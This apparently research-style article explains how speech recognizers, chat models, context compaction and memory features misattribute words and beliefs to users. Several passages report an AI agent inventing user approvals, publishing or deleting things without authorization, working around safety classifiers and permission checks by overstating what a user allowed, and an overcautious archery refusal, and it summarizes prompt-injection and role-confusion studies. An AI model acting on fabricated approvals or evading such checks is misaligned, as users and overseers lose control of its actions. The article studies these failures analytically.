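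Creating 75 identities for 12 people scatters each person's statements, but merging two people into one identity is worse for attribution because it credits one with the other's words. Overlapping speech can contaminate the voice samples. In a test on 20 meetings, including overlapping speech in the samples barely changed the error rate within meetings but raised the rate across meetings from 41.4% to 67.8%.

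### Correcting speaker labels with a language model

A language model can correct some speaker labels because the wording often shows where a turn ends. It might well move "Not" back to Dana. Wang and colleagues gave a model the labelled transcript and had it move misplaced words to the right speaker. They then copied the new labels onto the original words, so the model couldn't change the wording.

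On 172 telephone conversations, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained for this task cut the word diarization error rate from 5.3% to 2.4%. Versions without that training raised it to between 5.9% and 16.6% and often left out large parts of the transcript.

Later experiments with Gemma 4, a 2026 Google model, found a problem that training on the task did not solve. The trained model improved the labels in phone calls but raised the WDER in four-person meetings from 15.7% to 17.6%. Wang and colleagues counted the words it had relabelled in those meetings:

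| Length of relabelled passage | Words fixed | Words broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 words | 585 | 397 |
| 6 words or more | 328 | 1,547 |

If a sentence on a two-person call doesn't belong to one speaker, it must belong to the other, but in a four-person meeting three other people could have said it, and the text of a long statement rarely shows which one did. A version of the correction model trained to make more local corrections lowered the word diarization error rate (WDER) on meetings to 14.9%, slightly below the rate for the original labels.

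*From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes another approach, which uses the sound to decide which labels the language model may change. The software compares each segment with the most similar-sounding segments in the recording and consults the language model only if most of those have a different label.

Using wording to correct speaker labels could also introduce a bias that these error rates don't measure. The model assigns a sentence to the person who seems most likely to have said it, so it may do worst when someone says something unexpected. For example, if Dana's manager argued against the manager's own proposal, the model might attribute the argument to Dana.

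### Sentences that nobody spoke

Transcription software can also invent speech. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

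Speech recognition systems can easily attribute invented words to a real person. Under the joining rule that Wang and colleagues describe, words in a silent gap go to whoever spoke nearest in time. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that in a 2025 test, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, and that the text was often a repeated acknowledgement. If a system invents an "okay" after a question, the transcript could appear to show that someone consented.

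In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper large-v3's internal activity while it ran. This cut the share of non-speech recordings for which the model produced text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

Newer recognizers still invent text when no one is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for about 25% of noise-only files, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5%. The rate for the unmodified Whisper large-v3 was 40% on one set of recordings and 87% on another, so the test recordings differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The figures also come from recordings without speech, so they don't show how often a current recognizer would invent a sentence in an ordinary meeting.

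### Errors in finished notes

There is little evidence on how often these mistakes reach the notes of real workplace meetings. Porada and colleagues used synthetic meetings in their main test, and Vispute and colleagues leave the effect of wrong speaker labels on summaries and task assignments to future work.

There is more evidence on AI medical scribes, which draft a clinician's notes from a recorded consultation. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of staff surveyed during an outpatient trial had noticed invented content at least once, including allergies and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. The share of notes with an error could be much lower.

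*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe that also used video made errors in 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) in simulated conversations about patients' medication. Of these, 36 were false entries and 10 were omissions. One dangerous error recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

When a patient speaks through an interpreter, an AI scribe can attribute the interpreter's mistakes to the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting errors, of which 11 appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. Errors in interpreting the patient were far more likely to appear (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10). The notes misreported what the patient said, even if the scribes recorded the interpreter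 accurately.

Relatives and staff create similar confusion. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that included symptoms reported by someone other than the patient. One draft listed a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the conversation was included in the notes of the patient in the room. The interviews don't establish how common such errors are.

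## How a chat model mistakes other text for the user's words

A chat model can mistake other text, including text it wrote itself, for the user's words and then carry out an instruction that nobody gave. This can happen even though typed chats have no voices to confuse and software can record which words the user typed.

### How role labels work

On screen, a chat is a series of separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its messages. It joins the messages together and puts a role label in front of each. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, give the format for Meta's Llama 3 models. When a user has just sent a first message, the sequence contains:

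1. a marker for the beginning of the text
2. a label reading "system", the developer's instructions, and a marker that ends the turn
3. a label reading "user", the user's message, and the same end marker
4. a label reading "assistant", with nothing after it yet

The model continues from there, one token at a time. It normally ends its reply with the end marker, and the harness then stops it and waits for the user.

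A model learns language by predicting text, including both sides of conversations, so it can write the user's next message. If it produces a plausible user reply instead of the end marker, the harness may not stop it. The invented reply then becomes part of the sequence, and the model continues from it as it would from a real one.

The "user" label also covers much more than what people type. When a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, uses a tool, the software running it often labels the result "user". *role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, an analysis of 88 conversations with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, counted 17,305 entries with that label. People could plausibly have typed only about 2,300 of them (13.3%). A second label inside the entry can identify a tool result, but a program that read only the outer label would attribute thousands of entries to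 users who never wrote them.

Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* treats user messages as coming from the end user and system messages as coming from the app's operator. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting apps to models, Claude Opus 4.8 became the first Claude model to accept system messages partway through a conversation in May 2026. Before that, a harness could add a notice only by changing the opening instructions or labeling the notice as a user message. The guide advises developers never to put a notice from the harness in the same block as the user's words.

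### Reports of invented instructions

*The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes the best-known case. Dwyer, a software developer, asked Claude to preview an article on his computer and tell him the five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the typos and republished the article. Claude could publish without asking because Dwyer had switched off permission checks for his agents.

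In Dwyer's second example, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try the missing routes again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would check those routes himself.

Dwyer later collected similar cases from other people. A Reddit user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an Nvidia processor, and then claimed the user had given the instruction. In another case, Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as permission to save the changes to the project's history.

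*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post by Young on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar error that occurred while Claude Code was monitoring the training of AI models unattended. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to monitor the training differently, which it followed. Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

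One reader of the post had seen a related failure in March. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes, and then a notification arrived that a background task had finished. The next message began, "Yes, please commit." The reader interrupted to say they hadn't typed that, and Claude agreed to disregard it.

The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, another company's coding tool, described it in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The user had selected Opus 4.7, and the conversation contained replies they had not sent, including one in Chinese that meant "I choose B".

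Several of the invented messages answered a question Claude had just asked, as one would expect from a model predicting the next line of a conversation. A commenter on Young's post suggested a more worrying possibility, that a model could cut corners and still be obedient by inventing a user who permits it. The flight search fits that idea, because the invented reply excused Claude from finishing. The typo case fits less well, because Dwyer had asked only for a list and publishing the article was extra work.

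All of these reports come from users who noticed something wrong and chose to post about it, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The closest official figure is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, combined with those in which it launched other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

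That group is both broader and narrower than invented instructions. It includes workarounds unrelated to the user's words, and a model can overstate a real authorization without inventing a message. A completion is a single output, and an agent can produce hundreds in a long session, so the share of sessions affected could be considerably higher than the share of completions. The card's executive summary reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs", but gives no separate rate for invented user messages.

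### Three explanations

In April, Dwyer (2026) argued in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the harness was somehow labelling Claude's internal reasoning as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so sure that he had given the instruction. After the article drew wide attention, he added an update reporting doubts about this. People had described similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The errors also seemed to occur as a conversation approached the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once.

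The raw message log, which holds the entries and labels as the harness stored them, could help to decide between these explanations:

| Explanation | What the raw log would show |
|---|---|
| The harness stores the wrong label | The invented sentence in an entry of its own, labelled "user", with no matching keyboard input |
| The model misreads a correct label | The sentence under the "assistant" label, followed by messages from the model that treat it as the user's |
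| Errors grow as the context fills | Either of these patterns, more often when the context is nearly full |

One log could distinguish the first two explanations, but testing the third would take many logs from both short and long sessions. The third could also be true alongside either of the others, since it concerns when errors happen rather than where they start.

Anthropic has confirmed that its harness sometimes mislabels the source of a message. It reports that until a fix in June 2026, Claude Code treated automatic messages from scheduled tasks and other services as if the user had typed them. In auto mode, where a second model checks actions in place of a person, these messages could count as the user's approval of a pending action. Anthropic also fixed the opposite error, in which Claude Code labeled some messages typed by users as coming from the main AI agent. Neither fix concerned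 sentences that Claude had written, so the fixes don't show what happened to Dwyer.

**Misread labels** fit the March case better. In the reader's excerpt, the terminal marks "Yes, please commit" with the same symbol as Claude's other messages and the person's typing with a different one, so the harness had apparently recorded the sentence as Claude's. The Cursor report also supports this explanation, because a labelling fault in Claude Code wouldn't affect another company's harness.

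A later fix also supports this reading. In July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's notifications about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". If the harness had stored those approvals under the wrong label, the obvious repair would have been to correct the label.

The harness may still contribute without storing a wrong label. If Claude asks a question and the next entry under "user" is an automatic notification, the model may make up a reply from the person because one would normally appear there. That would explain the March case, and why explicitly stating that nobody has replied might help.

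The evidence that a full context causes these mistakes is weaker. Long sessions contain more messages, so people would report more errors from them even if every message carried the same risk. A fault in the harness can also look like the model losing track. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices in Claude Code to a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning.

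Claude's own account of who wrote a message isn't conclusive. It has no separate memory of what the user typed, so it has to infer who wrote a sentence from the same conversation. It told Dwyer that the message was his, but told the LessWrong reader that a similar message was not theirs. The wording of their questions may have influenced the answers.

### What models learn instead of roles

It would be hard to explain how a model could mistake its own words for the user's if it relied on the labels. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether training teaches models to use the labels. They trained two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, to treat system text as instructions and user text only as material to work on. For example, if the system text asked for a question to be classified and the user wrote, "What if humans could live forever?", the right response was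 "Hypothetical", not an opinion about immortality.

One of the shortcuts the models learned was to recognize the type of task. When the researchers swapped the system and user text, the outputs hardly changed, so the models were following whichever text looked like a familiar instruction. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely removed this shortcut.

The models then relied on another shortcut, treating text near the beginning as the instructions. In one test, the system text told the model to check whether the user's message contained a password. The model did this correctly every time when that instruction came first. When the researchers put general advice such as "Safeguard truth and accuracy" before it, performance fell below 50%. Moving the password instruction further from the beginning without adding meaningful text also made the model treat it less like an instruction.

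Wang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the labels are too weak a signal, because each is only a few tokens long and models see little text in that format before they are trained for chat. Making the labels more distinctive helped only a little, so the researchers changed the position number that accompanies every token. They added a gap of 256 or 512 between the system tokens and the user tokens. If the last system token is number 8, a gap of 512 makes the first user token number 521 instead of 9. This keeps the words in the same order but marks every user token as belonging to a different part of the input.

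On the two hardest tests, in which user text tried to override or extract the system's instructions, the gap raised Llama's success rate from 33% to 37% on one and from 33% to 62% on the other. Gemma's rose from 37% to 50% and from 70% to 92%. Llama did slightly worse on one of the easier tests, and performance on ordinary requests hardly changed.

These experiments tested the boundary between system and user, whereas Dwyer's case involves the one between user and assistant. A long chat also crosses the user-assistant boundary many times, so a single gap wouldn't be enough. But the results show that a model can appear to respect roles while relying on something else. In another test, the researchers put an instruction to ignore the rules in either the system or the user text. An unmodified GPT-3.5 model kept to the rules 74% of the time when the instruction was in the system text and 100%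 when it was in the user text. After training to resist such instructions, the figures were 99.2% and 99.8%, so the model had become safer but responded almost the same way whichever role the instruction came from.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds, even when its label indicates someone else. For example, a model may attribute "Yes, please commit" to the user because it sounds like something a user would say, even if the user didn't write it.

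### When a session is compressed

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window. Most harnesses then use compaction, in which a model summarizes the session and the harness replaces the earlier messages with the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window. Compaction can also happen sooner. Since October 2026, some versions of Claude Code have summarized long conversations that the user leaves idle, and they may continue from the summary when the user returns (Anthropic, 2026).

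Compaction replaces the original messages and their role labels with a summary written by a model. The user's requests and the model's suggestions then appear in the same text, and only its wording shows which was which.

Suppose Dana asks an agent to draft an email to her manager about the deadline and to send nothing until she says so. The agent writes a draft and proposes copying in the HR department. Dana replies, "Let me think about that." If compaction happens at this point, the summary might read, "Dana is emailing her manager about the deadline, with HR copied in. Next step: send the email." This summary presents the agent's proposal as Dana's decision and omits her condition. When she returns and writes, "Let's continue," the agent may send the email.

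In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." After compaction, a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

| | Sessions with unauthorized deletions |
|---|---|
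| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted emails in two of the 25 where the summaries kept the user's instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where they did not (37%). The sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 starting points with five different continuation messages each.

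The researchers then tested how well various compaction methods kept 15 different instructions of this kind, such as rules about what an agent may do or reveal. On average, the instructions survived only 17% of the time. The ordinary chats in the test were artificial, though. They were about 128 conversations joined end to end, so a summarizer could have assumed an early instruction no longer applied, even though it began, "For the rest of this session". In more natural coding sessions, with constraints from real problem reports, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

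Salle and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

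Summaries made for compaction focus on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, because the agent needs these to continue. A model's proposal can easily look like a next step, so a summary may keep it but omit the user's "Let me think about that" or "don't touch the other files", which don't advance the task. An agent can often recover its progress by rereading its files, but a user's restriction may exist only in the conversation.

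Tests of whether an agent completes its work can therefore miss the loss. Salle and colleagues found that the compaction threshold made no measurable difference to task performance for the two models with the largest context windows. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of a coding agent, reports that users often notice a change after compaction even when the agent still has its plan, instructions and files.

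These experiments measured lost instructions, not how often a summary reports an approval that the user never gave. The two errors are closely related, because a summary that drops "don't act until I tell you to" can make a proposal look approved. The inbox experiment shows that the difference between a proposal and an approval can affect what an agent does. The error can also outlast the session if a system builds a memory entry from the summary.

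Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose having a separate component extract the user's constraints and attach them to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three main settings, and models then followed them in 93–96% of test questions. Asking the summarizer to pay attention to constraints worked much less well and kept fewer than 40% in the joined chats.

Another option is to save the full conversation to a file before compaction and tell the agent where to find it. In Salle and colleagues' tests, this did not improve task performance, and one model did worse on one benchmark. But the file is useful for checking who said what. If Dana's manager receives an email Dana never approved, the file would still contain her reply, "Let me think about that," under her own label.

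## How replies restate a user's beliefs and motives wrongly

Chat assistants often begin a reply by restating what they take the user to mean. Suppose Dana asks, as before, whether her manager moved her deadline because she complained about overtime, and the assistant answers, "So you believe your manager is punishing you for speaking up. That must feel awful." The reply attributes to her a belief and a feeling that she didn't express, even though the model's input contains her exact question, correctly labeled as hers.

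When a reply misstates a user's beliefs or motives, the error appears in front of the person best able to correct it, unlike an error in a summary. How much that helps depends on whether the user corrects it and on what the model does if she doesn't.

### A restatement as a proposal

Researchers who study conversation call this kind of restatement a formulation. The standard account is Heritage and Watson's *Formulations as conversational objects* (1979). Hak and de Boer (1996) explain in *Formulations in first encounters* that a formulation keeps part of what someone said, drops part and changes part. It offers a "candidate reading", which the original speaker can accept or reject. Some formulations give the gist of what the person said, while others draw out an implication, called an upshot.

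In one of Heritage and Watson's examples, a respondent tells an interviewer that "we" have never hesitated to act where freedom is being abused. The interviewer concludes that they might again "use the law against unions". The respondent answers, "Not necessarily against unions". The restatement was wrong, or at least too narrow, but the respondent could correct it because the interviewer said it aloud.

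People usually accept a restatement, though. Hak and de Boer report that confirmations are "massively preferred", which in this field means that they are expected and easier to give. Rejecting a restatement can imply that the other person wasn't following, so a "yes" is fairly weak evidence that the restatement was right. In another example, a woman tells a radio interviewer that she almost jumped in a river one weekend at college, when she was alone and life didn't seem worth living. The interviewer says she was prepared to kill herself because of her weight. She says "Yes", but then gives a different reason: she saw nothing in life to look forward to.

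Restatements can also serve the purposes of whoever makes them. *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) describes a therapist who asks a client why his hallucinations started. The client says he doesn't know. The therapist then asks whether he is saying that he thinks it was the argument with his father, and he replies, "Yeah, I would think so". The client had apparently mentioned the argument before, but the therapist presented it as the cause. If a chatbot answered Dana's "I'm not sure" in the same way, she might well agree too.

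### When the user lets it pass

In spoken conversation, people often stop talking after restating what the other person said, and they notice if the other person doesn't respond. A chatbot typically follows its restatement with several paragraphs of advice, so the user may pass over the restatement without agreeing with it.

But the line stays in the model's input, and later replies can build on it. If Dana next asks for help with an email to HR about her hours, the assistant might write, "I believe I am being punished for raising concerns about overtime." If she sends the email without reading it closely, she will have made that accusation to HR.

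Experiments on incomplete requests suggest that models hold on to early guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them full instructions either at once or over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a final answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily. Dana's request for "an email to my manager about the deadline", for example, doesn't say whether she wants to complain, ask for a reason or accept the new date. A model that assumes a complaint in its first draft may keep that tone in every later draft.

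*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users in those tests never corrected a wrong assumption, and argues that making assumptions early isn't simply an error. It also reports recovering much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's input. The objection is a good one for users who correct mistakes, but a simulated user who never does is a reasonable stand-in for someone who skims the reply. Both papers measure task performance, so they don't show how often a model presents its guess as the user's own view.

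Repeated mistakes about a user may matter more than a single one. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) tested small open models and found that the influence of a single assertion faded by about 80% per turn. Facts about the user that had built up over several turns kept 78% of their influence after a stretch of neutral conversation. Chen didn't test mistaken restatements, so it is only a guess that they behave the same way.

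These errors are hard to count when users don't object. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of Ash, a mental health chatbot, into more than 35 categories. One covers cases in which the chatbot invents or misremembers the user's experiences, feelings or history, but only if the user explicitly corrects or objects to the error. This condition makes the category easier to apply, but it excludes every false statement that a user lets pass.

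### Denying a belief that the user stated

A model can also get a user's belief wrong by denying that the user holds it. If someone writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?", the correct answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. A model that answers "No" has answered whether Sydney is the capital instead of whether the user believes it is.

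*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The most relevant task uses 500 true and 500 false statements in the form above, with "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable" as the possible answers.

The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A summary from Nature Asia (2025) reports that models released since GPT-4o (May 2024) were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6%, only slightly worse. When the belief was attributed to someone else ("Mary believes that..."),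 the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. These models could evidently represent a false belief, but they tended to correct a user who held one instead of acknowledging it.

More recent work supports that explanation. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open-weight models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series, on the same statements with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were more accurate on true claims than on false ones, by 28 percentage points with "I believe", 49 with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". Part of the gap for "I vaguely remember" may be defensible, because "remember", like "know", usually implies that the claim is true.

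When users wrote "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and the models scored 14 points lower on true claims than on false ones. They apparently had trouble attributing doubt about a true claim to a user.

Nguyen and Salim then added instructions about fact-checking. The table gives average accuracy on false claims:

| The user's wording | No added instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to fact-check |
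|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One added instruction made a large difference, so the models could mostly do the task but were answering the wrong question. Their written reasoning also supports this, since on false claims they were right 25.1% of the time when the reasoning mainly checked the facts and 75.8% of the time otherwise.

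Forbidding assistants to fact-check users would be a poor general fix, because people with false beliefs about their medication need to hear that they are wrong. An assistant can acknowledge a belief and correct it in the same reply, but a record of what the user said should keep the belief as the user stated it.

Neither study tested the leading closed models of 2026. This task also can't detect the error in Dana's case, because the correct answer is always "Yes" and a model that attributed to users every belief anyone mentioned would get a perfect score.

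### Guessing feelings and motives

Models also guess why someone is asking. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models for their three most likely "mental models" of the person who wrote a message. One message, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, was about ignoring reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a 30% probability that the writer knew they might be in the wrong but wanted validation or reassurance.

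In the models' guesses about three sets of messages on personal problems and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of responses. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a separate study, people asking the same question expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for this difference.

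Human annotators found many of the guesses convincing and rated GPT-4o's 4.3 out of 5 on average. But the annotators were judging other people's messages, so their ratings show that the guesses were plausible, not whether the writers had those motives. The models were also asked to guess, so the percentages don't show how often they would volunteer a guess in an ordinary reply.

A model's guess about a user can affect the reply without appearing in it. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between assuming that a user wanted emotional support and giving a validating answer. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the method with 300 requests for advice and found a weaker correlation of 0.31 for its unmodified model.

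In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the previous version of ChatGPT's most-used model was sometimes "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". When a user asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", the older model began by telling them, "you're not broken", reassuring them about a fear they hadn't expressed.

OpenAI presents the new model's answer as an improvement, and it does drop that line. But it also includes claims about what the user wants from a relationship, "based on how you talk about relationships", and about the user moving to New York soon. Neither is in the question. The model may have taken this information from earlier conversations, but OpenAI doesn't show a source, so readers can't tell whether the user ever said these things.

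### Suspecting harmful intent

In another example from the same announcement, a user asked for help with "trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario", and the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, treated the request as potentially dangerous. It offered to explain the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target, because that could make a weapon more effective. It then asked whether the request was for a game, a story, learning physics or real archery, but said it would give a "safe version" either way, so an archer could answer honestly and still not get the calculation. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight, the distance and the wind.

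Archery is a sport, and nothing in the request suggested that the user intended to hurt anyone. The older model's reply was overcautious, but it didn't falsely attribute that intention to the user, as "I can't help you hurt someone" would have. The reason it gave was based on what the calculation could do, which would apply to any user.

Tests of excessive caution generally count how often a model refuses harmless requests, so they can miss false claims about a user's motives. A model can refuse without mentioning motives at all, or comply and still accuse the user of something. If Dana asked how to save copies of her work emails, an assistant might give full instructions and add, "I understand you want to get back at your manager." That reply would count as a success because the assistant didn't refuse. To measure false attributions of intent, researchers would have to check what the reply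 says about the user, whether or not it helps.

### Restating, asking or guessing

The best argument for restating a user's beliefs and motives is that a model's assumptions about them can shape its answer even when it doesn't state them, and users can correct only the assumptions they see. Hak and de Boer describe a psychiatric nurse whose patient told him that radio and television had broadcast who she slept with. He said "Strange", and she agreed. He later told a colleague that she had delusional ideas. He may well have been right, but she couldn't respond to that assessment because he never shared it with her.

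Restating may also help a distressed person feel understood, and therapists do it often. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* identified 147 formulations and 45 cases of mirroring in recorded sessions. Those counts show that restating is a normal part of therapy, but they don't show whether it works, especially when a chatbot does it. A therapist can also hear hesitation. One of Antaki and colleagues' clients paused for 1.2 seconds before agreeing with a restatement, which a typed "yeah" would not have shown.

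The case against is that people tend to accept restatements, or ignore them, and a wrong one then looks settled. How serious that is depends on the wording. The assistant could respond to Dana in any of these ways:

| Reply | Example | If Dana ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "So you believe your manager is punishing you for complaining." | The chat contains an uncorrected claim about what she believes |
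| Question | "Do you suspect your manager of punishing you, or are you still working out what happened?" | Her view remains open |
| Labelled guess | "You asked whether your complaint was the reason. My guess is that you're worried about being punished, but you haven't said so." | The chat contains a guess that is clearly the assistant's |

*Doing-together with words*, an analysis of a psychoanalytic session, distinguishes a formulation, which restates what the client said from the client's perspective, from an interpretation, which gives the therapist's view. The restatement to Dana is misleading because it is an interpretation, but "So you believe" presents it as a formulation. When the therapist told a client who felt helpless that she had strength she was unaware of, he began with "To this I would add", so she could tell that the idea was his.

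The question is safer, although it still introduces the idea of punishment and delays the answer if the assistant waits for a reply. That delay is worthwhile before drafting a complaint to HR, where a wrong assumption could damage Dana's relationship with her manager. For general advice, the assistant can label its guess and continue, so that Dana can see what it has assumed.

Often the assistant doesn't need to describe the user's beliefs or motives. Restating Dana's question as "You're asking whether your overtime complaint led to the deadline changes" would expose a misunderstanding just as well, but attributes to her only what she asked.

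## How memory features record false facts about a user

A user can see when a reply misstates what she thinks, but memory features usually write their notes in the background, and a model may read them weeks later without the original conversation. If Dana asks a question about her deadline and the feature records "Dana's manager is retaliating against her", a model can't tell from the note that she only asked a question.

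### The four operations

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, divide the work of a memory system into four operations:

1. **Extraction (*E*)** picks out information worth keeping from a conversation and writes it as short entries.
2. **Updating (*U*)** changes or deletes entries when new information arrives.
3. **Retrieval (*R*)** finds the entries relevant to a question.
4. **Answering (*Q*)** puts the retrieved entries and the question into a prompt, from which a model, *A*, writes the reply.

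In their notation, *D* is the conversation and $q_j$ is a question that the user asks later:

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{R}_j = R(\hat{M}, q_j), \qquad \hat{y}_j = A(\hat{R}_j, q_j)$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is everything in the store, $\hat{R}_j$ is the part that retrieval returns, and $\hat{y}_j$ is the answer. Each operation uses the previous one's output, so the answering model normally receives neither the conversation nor the rest of the store.

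Suppose Dana had corrected herself, as in an earlier example, by writing, "Sorry, it was only once. The other change was my idea." A month later she asks how often her manager moved the deadline, and the assistant answers, "Twice." Any of the four operations could be responsible:

| Operation that failed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The system stored "Manager moved deadline twice" from her first message and nothing from her correction |
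| Updating | The system extracted the correction but failed to change the old entry |
| Retrieval | The store contained the corrected entry, but the search returned only an older note about "repeated deadline changes" |
| Answering | The model received the corrected entry and still wrote "twice" |

Most tests of memory systems compare only the final answer with the correct one and report the share that match. All four failures look the same in these tests, although they need different repairs. A correct answer also doesn't show that the store is accurate, because a question about the number of deadline changes wouldn't reveal a false entry about retaliation.

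### How often each operation fails

HaluMem tests extraction, updating and answering separately. Its developers used language models to invent 20 users and write a long series of conversations between each user and an assistant. They planned what each conversation should reveal before generating it, so they had a list of the entries a good system would store. Human annotators checked 700 of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

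Two datasets, HaluMem-Medium and HaluMem-Long, contain the same 14,948 reference entries, called memory points, and the same 3,467 questions. HaluMem-Medium has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. HaluMem-Long pads the same conversations to about a million tokens with unrelated questions and answers, mostly about facts and mathematics.

GPT-4o graded the results on several measures, including:

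- **Recall:** the share of the expected entries that the system extracted.
- **Accuracy:** the average score of the entries it extracted, where an entry gets 1 if the source supports all of it, 0.5 if the source supports part of it and 0 if it supports none.
- **Omission rate:** the share of expected updates that the system missed, or of questions that it left unanswered or only partly answered because information was missing.

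In symbols, with $s_j$ as the score of entry *j*:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{N_{\text{extracted}}}, \qquad \text{Omission rate} = \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

The results for HaluMem-Medium were:

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Updates correct | Updates omitted | Answers correct | Answers false | Answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
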